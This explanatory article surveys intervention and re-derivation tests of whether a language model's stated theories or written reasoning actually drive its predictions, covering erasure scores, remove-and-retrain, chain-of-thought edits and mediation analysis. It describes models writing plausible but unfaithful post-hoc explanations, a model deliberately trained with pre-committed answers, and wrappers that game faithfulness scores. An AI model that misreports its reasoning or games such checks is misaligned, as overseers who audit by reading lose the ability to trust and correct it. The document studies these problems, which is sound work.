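# Testing whether an AI's stated theories drive its predictions: intervention and re-derivation tests

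## What it means for a stated theory to drive a prediction

Intervention tests and re-derivation tests check whether an AI system's predictions depend on the theories stated with them. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can read a set of observations, write a general claim that would explain them, and predict how a new case will turn out. The model may have based the prediction on the claim, or it may have reached the prediction some other way and then written a claim that fits, and the written output looks alike in both cases.

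In a small invented example, a system reads 20 records of seeds (the data). Each record shows whether the seed was watered, whether it stood in the light or in the dark, and whether it sprouted. The system then writes "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light". This is its stated theory, which can also be called a rule because it is a single short generalization. Someone then asks about a watered seed in the dark (the query), and the system gives a probability of 0.90 that the seed will sprout (the prediction).

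*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models form and use hypotheses, defines applying a hypothesis as deriving a new observation from it, written h(c) = o. The hypothesis h takes the circumstances c and returns the observation o that one should expect. Given the circumstances "watered, dark", the seed rule returns "sprouts". The rule contains no number, so a system that applied it would have to get its 0.90 from somewhere else, most naturally from the probability it assigns to the rule. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, He and Chen separate applying a hypothesis from forming it and from checking it against new evidence. The distinction matters because a system may be good at forming hypotheses but poor at applying them, in which case it can write a sensible theory and not use it.

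### Two paths to the same number

The system can reach its prediction of 0.90 in two ways. It can infer the rule from the records and then apply it, or it can take the direct route from the records to 0.90 without using the rule. Suppose ten of the 20 seeds got water and nine of those ten sprouted. Counting alone gives 0.90, and a system that had only counted could still write a rule from the same table when a user asked for one.

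A stated theory drives a prediction when the system uses that statement to compute the prediction, so that a different statement would have led to a different prediction. The different statement must have a different consequence for the case at hand. "Seeds sprout if they get water" uses other words but has the same consequence for a watered seed in the dark, so a system that relied on its rule should give about 0.90 under either wording. This definition draws on two ideas combined in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research on causes inside neural networks. The first is the mediator, which is whatever lies between an input and an output and carries the input's effect to the output. The second is counterfactual dependence, an idea from philosophy, which holds that an effect depends on a cause if it occurs when the cause does and would not have occurred otherwise.

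Agreement between the rule and the prediction is weak evidence that the rule drives the prediction. The two agree in the seed case, but both come from the same 20 records. If most watered seeds sprouted, a prediction based on counting them will be high, and a rule that someone writes to summarize the table will favour watering. The two would match even if no step in the computation connected them.

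In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal computation of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so the explanation is consistent with the answer, but the researchers did not find that procedure in the computation.

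When two theories both fit the data, agreement also doesn't show which one is producing the predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 79 small language models that learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. For a sentence like "The bird can sing", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. All the training sentences were like this, and all 79 models handled such sentences perfectly. On sentences like "The bird that can sing is asleep", where the two rules give different questions, some models moved the first auxiliary and others correctly moved the main clause's. A theory stating that models move the main clause's auxiliary would have matched all 79 on the ordinary sentences, even though some were following a different rule. Similarly, if every watered seed in the seed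 table had also stood in the light, nobody could tell a rule about water from a rule about water and light together.

### Driving, driving in part, and composing afterwards

By this definition, a theory can drive a prediction to different degrees. Suppose the system had read the same 20 records but stated a different rule, "seeds sprout only in the light", before it answered the query about the watered seed in the dark. If the theory drives the prediction, the probability should fall sharply, perhaps to 0.05. If the system composed its theory afterwards, the probability stays at 0.90. The probability might also fall to an intermediate value, such as 0.60, because the system uses both the rule and the direct route from the records to the prediction. In that case, the theory drives part of the prediction.

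All three patterns appear in simple arithmetic. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working it writes before its answer. A chain of thought is narrower than a theory, but it also comes between the question and the answer. In some runs the researchers corrupted the working. In others they left it alone and added a hint to the question that named a wrong answer. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023, did long additions, corrupting the working lowered its accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the misleading hint lowered it to 23%. The prompt shaped both the working and the answer, and the answer did not depend on the working. The paper calls this a common cause.

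Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to later models. When GPT-4 multiplied, randomizing its written working cut its accuracy from 82% to 4% and a misleading hint did not lower it, so the answer depended on the working. When the same model added, accuracy stayed above 99% with randomized working, but the hint lowered it by 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from nearly 100% to 28% on addition when its working was randomized, but the hint also had a small, statistically significant effect, which puts it in the mixed case. GPT-4's answers depended on its working in multiplication but not in addition, so one cannot classify a system by whether its words matter without specifying the task.

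However, the hint is a narrow test of the direct route and can fail to detect it. On a set of school word problems, neither the hint nor the randomized working significantly affected GPT-4's answers, a pattern that Fu and colleagues compare to memorizing the answer. They class this separately from explanations composed after the answer. But a memorized answer also bypasses the written working, so the two cases belong together when the question is whether the text produced the answer.

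"Afterwards" here refers to the order of computation, which may not match the order of the words. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model has determined before it writes any reasoning, even though the reader sees the reasoning first. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to build such a model on purpose. The researchers added the correct answer to the end of each training question, along with a request for plausible reasoning that leads up to it. They trained the model to write the same reasoning they used for their ordinary baseline, so a person who read only the reasoning could not have told the two sets of training examples apart.

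### True, plausible, driving

Whether a theory is true, whether it is plausible, and whether it drives a system's prediction are separate questions. One could test whether watered seeds sprout in the dark by watering some in a cupboard, and find out whether the rule is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, by asking a gardener. Neither would show whether the rule drives the 0.90, because that is a fact about the system. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, describes a correct method of addition and is convincing, but it did not drive the answer.

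False theories can drive predictions too, and it is important for science that they do. He and Chen point out that a researcher who wants to test a flawed hypothesis must first derive its consequences strictly, including the wrong ones, because the flaw is exposed when those consequences conflict with the experiment. Suppose a system states that seeds sprout only in the light but still gives a seed in the dark a 0.90 chance of sprouting. That prediction may well come true, and the error in the theory then goes unnoticed. He and Chen describe a benchmark that gives some reason to worry about this. Language models were nearly perfect at applying rules that match the real world but did far worse with rules that contradict it. High scores on true rules may therefore owe a good deal to what a model has already learned about the world, and less to the rule in the prompt than it seems.

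Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to sharpen the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and that human ratings of explanations therefore measure only plausibility. They also reject scoring an explanation against the right answer, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

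An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although by design the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

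Modern language models write so well that it is harder to tell whether a stated theory drives a prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. It also observes that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no extra information about how it produced the prediction. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for friendly, readable explanations may be making them less faithful. This is more a conjecture about incentives than a measured result, but readers' approval does not itself reward faithfulness.

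An explanation can be faithful without driving the prediction. Suppose the system got 0.90 by counting and afterwards wrote "nine of the ten watered seeds sprouted". The sentence is faithful because it reports what happened, but it didn't drive the prediction because the number was already fixed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) requires the process that writes such after-the-fact explanations to respond to whatever caused the answer, not just to the answer. A model that looked only at "0.90" and invented a likely reason for it would fail this requirement, no matter how often its guess was right.

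### Auditing by reading, and two ways to test it

This matters wherever people hope to supervise an AI system by reading what it writes. An inspector might read the seed rule, find it sound, and approve the system for use in a windowless germination room. If the rule drives the predictions, she has checked what produces them, and if she finds an error in the rule, she can correct it and expect the predictions to change accordingly. If the predictions come by the direct route, the system may respond to the next query in ways she could not foresee from the rule, and correcting the rule will change only the text. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for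 that judge.

The stakes are higher for designs whose case for safety rests partly on legible theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI that would state its theories, and makes it a core safety requirement that humans understand why the system produces the statements it does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a later version, in which the predictor can, by design, answer a query either directly or by averaging over statements that a second component proposes. When a system's makers call it inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating this as a claim until someone has tested it.

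An intervention test removes, edits or replaces the stated theory and measures how much the prediction changes. For example, a tester could replace the system's rule with "seeds sprout only in the light" and see how far the prediction moves from 0.90. A re-derivation test gives only the theory to an independent evaluator and compares the evaluator's predictions with the system's. In this example, a person, a program or another model that has never seen the 20 records would read the rule and estimate the probability that the watered seed in the dark will sprout.

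Anthropic carried out something like an intervention inside the model. Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answered "Austin", and the researchers could see an internal representation of Texas on the way to that answer. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The representation of the state therefore drove the answer, although the model had not written it down. Re-derivation would have shown less in the addition case, because an evaluator who carried the 1 would also have gotten 95 and found nothing wrong.

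Both families are older than today's language models, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early form of each. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's decision. In erasure, a researcher deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores come from this idea.

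## Erasure tests: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two scores that later work adopted for erasure tests on text. The benchmark combines seven datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable, checking a claim against a source, and reading the result of a clinical trial. An explanation in ERASER is a set of words marked in the input, not a theory. People had already marked the words they thought supported the right answer, and the overlap between their words and the model's measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues deleted words and recorded how the model's confidence changed.

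They defined the two scores as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full input, r is the set of marked words, and m is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose on the full input. The tester tracks that answer even if the model prefers another once some words are removed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates comprehensiveness with a short review, "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model rates it positive with confidence 0.7, and the confidence falls to 0.4 without the marked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the marked words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. Comprehensiveness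 is negative if the model becomes more confident without the marked words.

Many methods give every word an importance score rather than selecting specific words, so someone has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results, so that the outcome didn't depend on a single cut-off. They did the same for sufficiency, but kept only those words. They also ranked the words at random for comparison.

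The table gives their scores on three of the seven collections, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it. Attention ranks words by weights inside the network that control how much each word contributes to later steps. The gradient method ranks them by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. LIME removes words in many combinations and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

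| Ranking of words | Film reviews | Checking claims | Comparing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven collections. Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of them, but on claim checking it scored almost the same as a random ranking. These results gave early numerical support for distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. The networks were small by later standards, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. LIME's lead is also somewhat less informative because LIME ranks words by deleting them and observing the output, much as the test itself does.

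### From marked words to free text

A marked word is already part of the input, whereas a written explanation is extra text the model generates. Researchers have adapted the two scores to written explanations, but their methods differ in what they delete.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) describes RExC, a system that marks words in the input and uses them to query a source of background knowledge. RExC keeps the most relevant snippets, writes an explanation from them, and predicts the answer from the explanation and the input together. For a pair of sentences about men in a bicycle race, the snippets include "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people". These are general claims, so they are closer to a stated theory than marked words are.

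Majumder and colleagues computed both scores for the snippets on five tasks. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing the chosen snippets lowered accuracy by 0.49, compared with 0.14 for random snippets. Keeping only the chosen snippets lowered it by 0.09, compared with 0.51 for random ones. They measured accuracy instead of confidence and retrained the model after each removal. They present retraining as ERASER's procedure, although DeYoung and colleagues had reused the existing model.

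The fall of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. A version of RExC that used neither the marked words nor the background knowledge still reached 92.2% accuracy on this task, compared with 92.9% for the full system. If a network can learn the task that well from the sentences alone, a retrained network should recover most of its accuracy after losing the snippets. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the predictions depend on the stated knowledge.

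Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, adapted the scores to a model that answers questions about images and then explains its answers in a sentence. He estimated which parts of the image and the question most influenced the explanation, deleted those parts from the input rather than deleting the explanation itself, and measured the model's confidence in its answer. A high score means that the explanation and the answer rely on the same parts of the input, not that the answer relies on the explanation. In this model the answer could not rely on the explanation, because the model produced the answer first.

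Ambsdorf also built a variant whose explanation module received only the question and the chosen answer, with nothing from the network that had worked the answer out. This variant should have done badly, but on the language side it had the best sufficiency of all the versions he tested, on both datasets. On one dataset it scored 0.13, against 0.22 for the standard model (lower is better). Both modules received the same question, which may be enough to make them rely on the same words. Shared inputs therefore shouldn't be treated as a sign that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

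The closest precedent for deleting a stated theory is *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), a system trained to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of sentences, NILE writes three explanations, one in favour of each of these labels. A separate module then reads the pair and the explanations and scores the labels. Because the explanations reach this module as ordinary text, a tester can delete them and keep the sentences, or delete the sentences and keep the explanations.

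Kumar and Talukdar ran both deletions on several versions. In a version called Append, the module read the sentences and all three explanations as one long text. Its accuracy was 91.7% with the explanations and 91.2% without them, so it could predict the label almost as well from the sentences alone. Another version, called Independent, scored each label using only the sentences and that label's explanation. Its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8% without the explanations, about the same as guessing among three labels.

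The design guaranteed that fall, which would otherwise suggest excellent comprehensiveness. Without explanations to tell the labels apart, the module gives all three the same score. Kumar and Talukdar therefore also tried replacing each explanation with one written about another pair of sentences but supporting the same label. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%, when it should have collapsed if the module had been using the claims in the explanations.

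They suggest that the module was relying on the form of an explanation. For instance, explanations of a contradiction often state that someone cannot do two things at the same time. Once the module identifies which label an explanation supports, it can ignore the rest of the explanation and use the sentences to determine whether that label is right. Kumar and Talukdar retrained the module to prefer the explanation that belonged to the pair over others of the same form. The retrained module's accuracy fell to 35.3% with mismatched explanations.

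Sufficiency would have favoured the wrong version, since the module that mostly ignored the explanations' content reached 69.4% from the explanations alone, while the retrained module reached 46.1%. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that a tester needs probes designed for the particular task, because a correlation that the system does not use in the intended way can raise the general scores.

They also question designs in which a model writes an explanation and then predicts from that explanation alone. These designs score well on both measures almost automatically, since deleting the explanation leaves nothing to predict from. But the model must work out the label before it can write an explanation of the correct one, and the second step may only need to recognize that label in the wording, which is a form of leakage. In the seed example, a "theory" that read "this watered seed will sprout in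 the dark" would have nearly perfect sufficiency without explaining why the seed will sprout.

### Deleting a stated theory

The two scores need a small change before they can apply to a stated theory. The definitions here are an adaptation of ERASER's formulas and do not come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let D be the data, T the stated theory and q the query, and let p be the probability that the system gives to the outcome it first predicted. Then:

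comprehensiveness of T = p(D, T, q) − p(D, q)

sufficiency of T = p(D, T, q) − p(T, q)

The query stays in every run, because without it the system has nothing to predict. When the tester deletes the theory, she must also stop the system from writing a new one before it answers, or it may restate the same theory in other words. Averaging over several amounts of deleted text makes little sense for a single rule, because deleting half the words of "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light" does not leave half a theory. If a theory makes several separate claims, a tester could delete them one at a time.

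Suppose the seed system gives the watered seed in the dark a 0.90 chance of sprouting when it has the 20 records and its own rule. Its estimate falls to 0.86 with only the records and to 0.55 with only the rule. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

Taken at face value, both numbers are evidence against the rule driving the prediction. The system's original 0.90 falls only to 0.86 when the rule is removed, but it falls to 0.55 when the system has the rule alone. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the original 0.90 and leaves 0.55 − 0.86 = −0.31, so the records alone support the prediction much better than the rule alone does.

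However, the 0.35 does not prove that the system bypassed its rule. The 20 records are evidence for the rule, so deleting them could make even a system that reasoned entirely through its rule less confident.

A low sufficiency score can mislead in the opposite direction. If the system had given 0.88 with the rule alone, the rule would appear to be enough. But the system might have given 0.88 to the query with no rule at all, because it may have learned from its training texts that many seeds germinate in the dark. A tester should also record p(q), the probability that the system gives from the query alone. If p(q) is 0.50, a rule that yields 0.55 has moved the prediction by only 0.05.

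### What a small fall can mean

The low comprehensiveness of 0.04 is hard to interpret because the system still has all the evidence it needs to work out the deleted theory again. A stated theory is drawn from that evidence and adds no new observations, whereas the marked words deleted in ERASER are themselves part of the evidence.

At least three kinds of system could produce the same pair of numbers, 0.90 and 0.86:

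- A system that counts sprouted seeds, whether or not a rule is present.
- A system that reads its written rule and applies it. When the rule is missing, it silently infers the same rule from the records and applies that.
- A system that infers the rule internally every time and never consults the written copy.

The written rule drives the prediction only in the system that reads it. In the system that never reads the written copy, the rule may describe the computation faithfully, but changing the text would not change the prediction. In the system that predicts by counting, the rule neither describes the computation faithfully nor drives the prediction. A drop of 0.04 could occur in any of the three. Whether a statement drives a prediction depends on what would happen if the system had a different statement, and deletion only shows what happens if it has none.

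*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar ambiguity in image recognition. If deleting some pixels does not lower a model's accuracy, the pixels may have been useless to it, or other pixels may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues deleted different amounts and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show that the last of the redundant information had gone.

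A tester could do something similar with the seeds by removing records. With all 20, the system can easily work out the rule again, but with only three it probably cannot. If the written rule makes little difference to its predictions with 20 records and a large difference with three, the system can use the rule when it has few records. This would not establish that it used the rule when it had all 20.

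Replacing the theory is more informative than deleting it. Deleting the explanations from NILE's Append version could not rule out that the module normally used them and fell back on the sentences when they were missing. But when Kumar and Talukdar gave it mismatched explanations, it still scored 88.5%. The content of the explanations therefore had little influence even when they were present, and both results fit better with a module that predicts directly from the sentences. Replacement has its own problems, which also arise when researchers edit a model's written reasoning.

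### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A large fall in confidence is ambiguous too. The model may lose confidence because it relied on the removed words, or because a film review with half its words missing is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect in a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

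A smaller experiment used artificial data with 16 input variables, only four of which carried information about the answer. Variables were deleted in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so an explanation that pointed to all the wrong variables would have looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the informative variables started being deleted.

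Their remedy, called remove-and-retrain, is to delete the parts of every input that an explanation marks as important, in both the training and test data. A new model is then trained on the altered training data and its accuracy measured on the altered test data. Hooker and colleagues trained five new networks for each method and level of deletion, to average out chance differences between runs. Several popular methods of marking important pixels did no better on this test than marking pixels at random.

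Deleting a theory can cause the same problem. A system that has always seen a theory between the data and the query may give a different probability only because the usual format is broken. In the seed example, the drop was only 0.04, so there is little to explain. The drop of 0.35 after deleting the records is more suspect, because a prompt that gives a rule about seeds without observations may be unusual for such a system.

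The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one anyone set out to explain. The problem is worse for theories than for pixels. If a developer retrains the seed system without any theories, training will push the new system to predict directly from the records, even if the original always applied its stated rule. Retraining would then show that the task can be done without stated theories, but not whether the original system used them.

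Hooker and colleagues reply that the test remains meaningful when accuracy does fall, since the deleted parts were then very likely informative to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred maps of important pixels without using the image or the model, so the blurring could not add information about how the model works. Yet one form of blurring improved the map's remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

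This happens because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble one another, so scattered deletions leave most of the picture recognizable, while a solid patch can hide a whole object. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a randomly placed rectangle. Neither deletion used any information about a model. Blurred maps produce solid patches, so they benefit from the same effect.

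Song and colleagues also give a small proof, illustrated here with two coins. Suppose the correct answer is always the result of the first coin. Half of the models treat the first coin as important, the rest treat the second as important, and the explanation names whichever coin the given model treats as important. Deleting the named coin then removes the answer only half of the time. If the explanation instead names the first coin for every model, deleting the named coin always removes the answer. A retrained model then does worse, so the explanation gets a better score, although it no longer contains any information about the model. Remove-and-retrain measures how much the deleted material reveals about the correct answer, so an explanation can score well by describing the world accurately, as a true theory does whether or not the system used it.

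Hsia and colleagues report another remedy, which Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed in 2021. Developers add randomly masked copies of the inputs to a model's training data, so that inputs with missing parts no longer differ from what it was trained on. A developer could likewise train the seed system on a mixture of prompts, some without the theory and some without the records. The tested system would then be the same as the deployed one. This training might still teach the system to make predictions without a theory, so the result would apply only to the system trained this way, not to an earlier version.

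### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise both scores without changing any ordinary prediction or explanation. Their method works because a text with words missing is easy to recognize. They trained a second model, a case detector, to tell whether an input was a complete text, the marked words alone, or the text without them. In the last two cases, the detector also guessed which answer the original model had given.

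They then wrapped the detector around the original model. If the input was a complete text, the original model answered as usual. Otherwise, the wrapper gave the original answer a confidence of 1 if the input contained only the marked words and 0 if those words were missing. For the short film review, the model still rates the full text positive with confidence 0.7, but its confidence without the marked words falls from 0.4 to 0, so comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

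On the clinical-trials collection, with words marked by attention, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score, which measures how well the model does the task, stayed at 58.2. The paper lists the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for a second collection, which may be a copying error, so the film reviews are a safer example. There, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 and the F1 score stayed at 92.4. Even randomly marked words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, scored without it.

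In a one-off audit of a system whose developers never used the score as a target, it is fair to assume that nobody built in such a wrapper, and the score can be useful for diagnosis even if a determined developer could manipulate it. Hsia and colleagues are concerned with benchmarks, where people compete to raise a number. They argue that competing on a good benchmark should lead to real improvements, but that these scores can rise to near their maximum with no improvement in the explanations.

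The same weakness would matter if a developer trained a system to score well on comprehensiveness for its stated theories, because a missing theory is even easier to detect than a few missing words. The seed system could learn to answer 0.50 whenever no rule appears before the query, and to count seeds whenever one does. Its comprehensiveness would rise from 0.04 to 0.40, although the rule would have no more influence on the 0.90 than before. A tester could expose this by replacing the rule with a false one. The prompt would still contain a rule, so the system would still count the seeds and answer 0.90.

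## Deleting, corrupting and replacing a model's written reasoning

Researchers have run most replacement experiments on chains of thought. A chain of thought concerns a single question, whereas a theory covers many, so the results apply only partly to theories. They are still the largest body of evidence on whether a model's answer depends on the text it has just written.

Reasoning models learn in training to write at length before they answer. The 2026 results on these models seem contradictory at first. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models across 45,000 samples, and the hints reliably changed the answers. But when von Recum, Girrbach and Akata damaged the reasoning of nine models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), the models usually still reached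 the right answer.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started the reasoning of 12 models with a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer, let the models continue, and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. They tested each model with and without the insertion. To pass, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion in each case, unless the model explained why it had changed course. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Failures were most common in mathematics and code, and most were mismatches between reasoning and answer.

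Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had already solved, so each model could work the answer out again. The kind of edit also matters, because a hint, a false step and a deleted paragraph test different things.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. The most capable systems are the hardest to test in this way. Han and colleagues explain that companies often protect the reasoning of their closed models against editing, for example with digital signatures. When the researchers put the inserted argument into the conversation instead, the models often mistook it for something the user had written.

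### Four edits and what each isolates

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four edits to a model's written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and later researchers have kept using them. Most of the 2023 experiments used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That model is now old, but the logic of the edits also applies to newer models.

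The simplest edit is to cut the reasoning short. Lanham and colleagues cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after all six, the last four didn't affect the answer. They plotted how often the answer matched the one given after the full reasoning against how much of the reasoning remained, and used the area over the curve as a score. A score of 0 means cutting never changed the answer.

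Deleting part of the reasoning leaves the remaining sentences unchanged. To test whether the content of those sentences matters, the researchers had another model rewrite one of them to include a mistake, then had the original model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2% of the population. When the mistake changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

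*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting the written reasoning, which tests whether the model depends on it, from inserting an error, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. The table gives both scores and the model's accuracy for five of the eight collections.

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
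|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% on three collections of science questions. On the logic puzzles, writing the reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the text drives the answer.

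The other two edits test different explanations of why reasoning helps. A model might benefit from the extra computation it does while writing, whatever the words are. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, some as long as the longest chain for that question, and accuracy did not rise. Later work uses this edit more as a form of deletion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole text with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

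A model might also encode useful information in its choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. Paraphrasing should destroy such a code. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning without giving it the question, and accuracy stayed about the same on nearly all the collections. They reworded only the opening sentences and had the original model write the rest, because the last sentence usually states the answer and keeping it would have leaked that answer.

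On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on addition problems, the answers depended less on the reasoning as models got larger and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them. If so, a test on easy queries may show no influence from a stated theory even if the theory matters on hard ones.

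### Edits that imply a particular answer

In the television example, the model changed its answer to 4.67%, which is not what the edited working implied. Counting changed answers therefore doesn't show whether a model followed the edit. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits with a known target and checks whether the model switches to it, rather than measuring only how much worse it does.

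In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' written steps in tasks where a fixed calculation leads from those steps to the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a certain number of points, and then gives a total. If the researchers flip some of the marks, they can find the correct new total by addition. They ran 12 models on this and three other tasks, and checked whether each model's answer followed from its own steps and, after the edit, from the edited steps.

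On three of the four tasks, consistency fell by roughly 20 percentage points on average when the researchers required both answers to follow from the written reasoning. The largest fall was on a task where models trace a short computer program line by line and then state its output. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave answers that matched its own traces 74% of the time but edited traces only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the trace.

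A model might also fail to follow an edit because it can't do the calculation. To distinguish this from bypassing the steps, Somov and colleagues had models hand their steps to an external program that computed the answer. The gap shrank to less than 0.03 in most cases. They read this mainly as evidence that the calculation had been the obstacle, although for program tracing they conclude that capable models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the external program both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering from the source code. The result does suggest a practical remedy, which is to have a program apply the written steps so that they determine the answer.

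Instructions helped less. When Somov and colleagues told models that someone might have altered the steps and that they should trust the altered version, the effects were small and inconsistent. The researchers also trained models to prefer answers that followed the edits. On a fact-checking task, this raised one model's consistency with its own unedited steps from 72% to 93%, but the score that also required it to follow the edits went from 31% to 29%.

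### Direct and mediated effects

Editing the reasoning leaves the question in place, and the model may be able to answer from the question alone. Mediation analysis, a statistical method, splits the question's effect on the answer into an indirect effect, which runs through the reasoning, and a direct effect, which bypasses it.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, begin with a question and the reasoning for it, then create a second question with its own reasoning. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" becomes "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" They then mix the questions and the reasoning. Let A(x, r) be the model's accuracy, judged by the answer to the original question, when it sees question x with reasoning r. The original pair is x₀ and r₀, and the new pair is x₁ and r₁:

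indirect effect = A(x₀, r₀) − A(x₀, r₁)

direct effect = A(x₀, r₀) − A(x₁, r₀)

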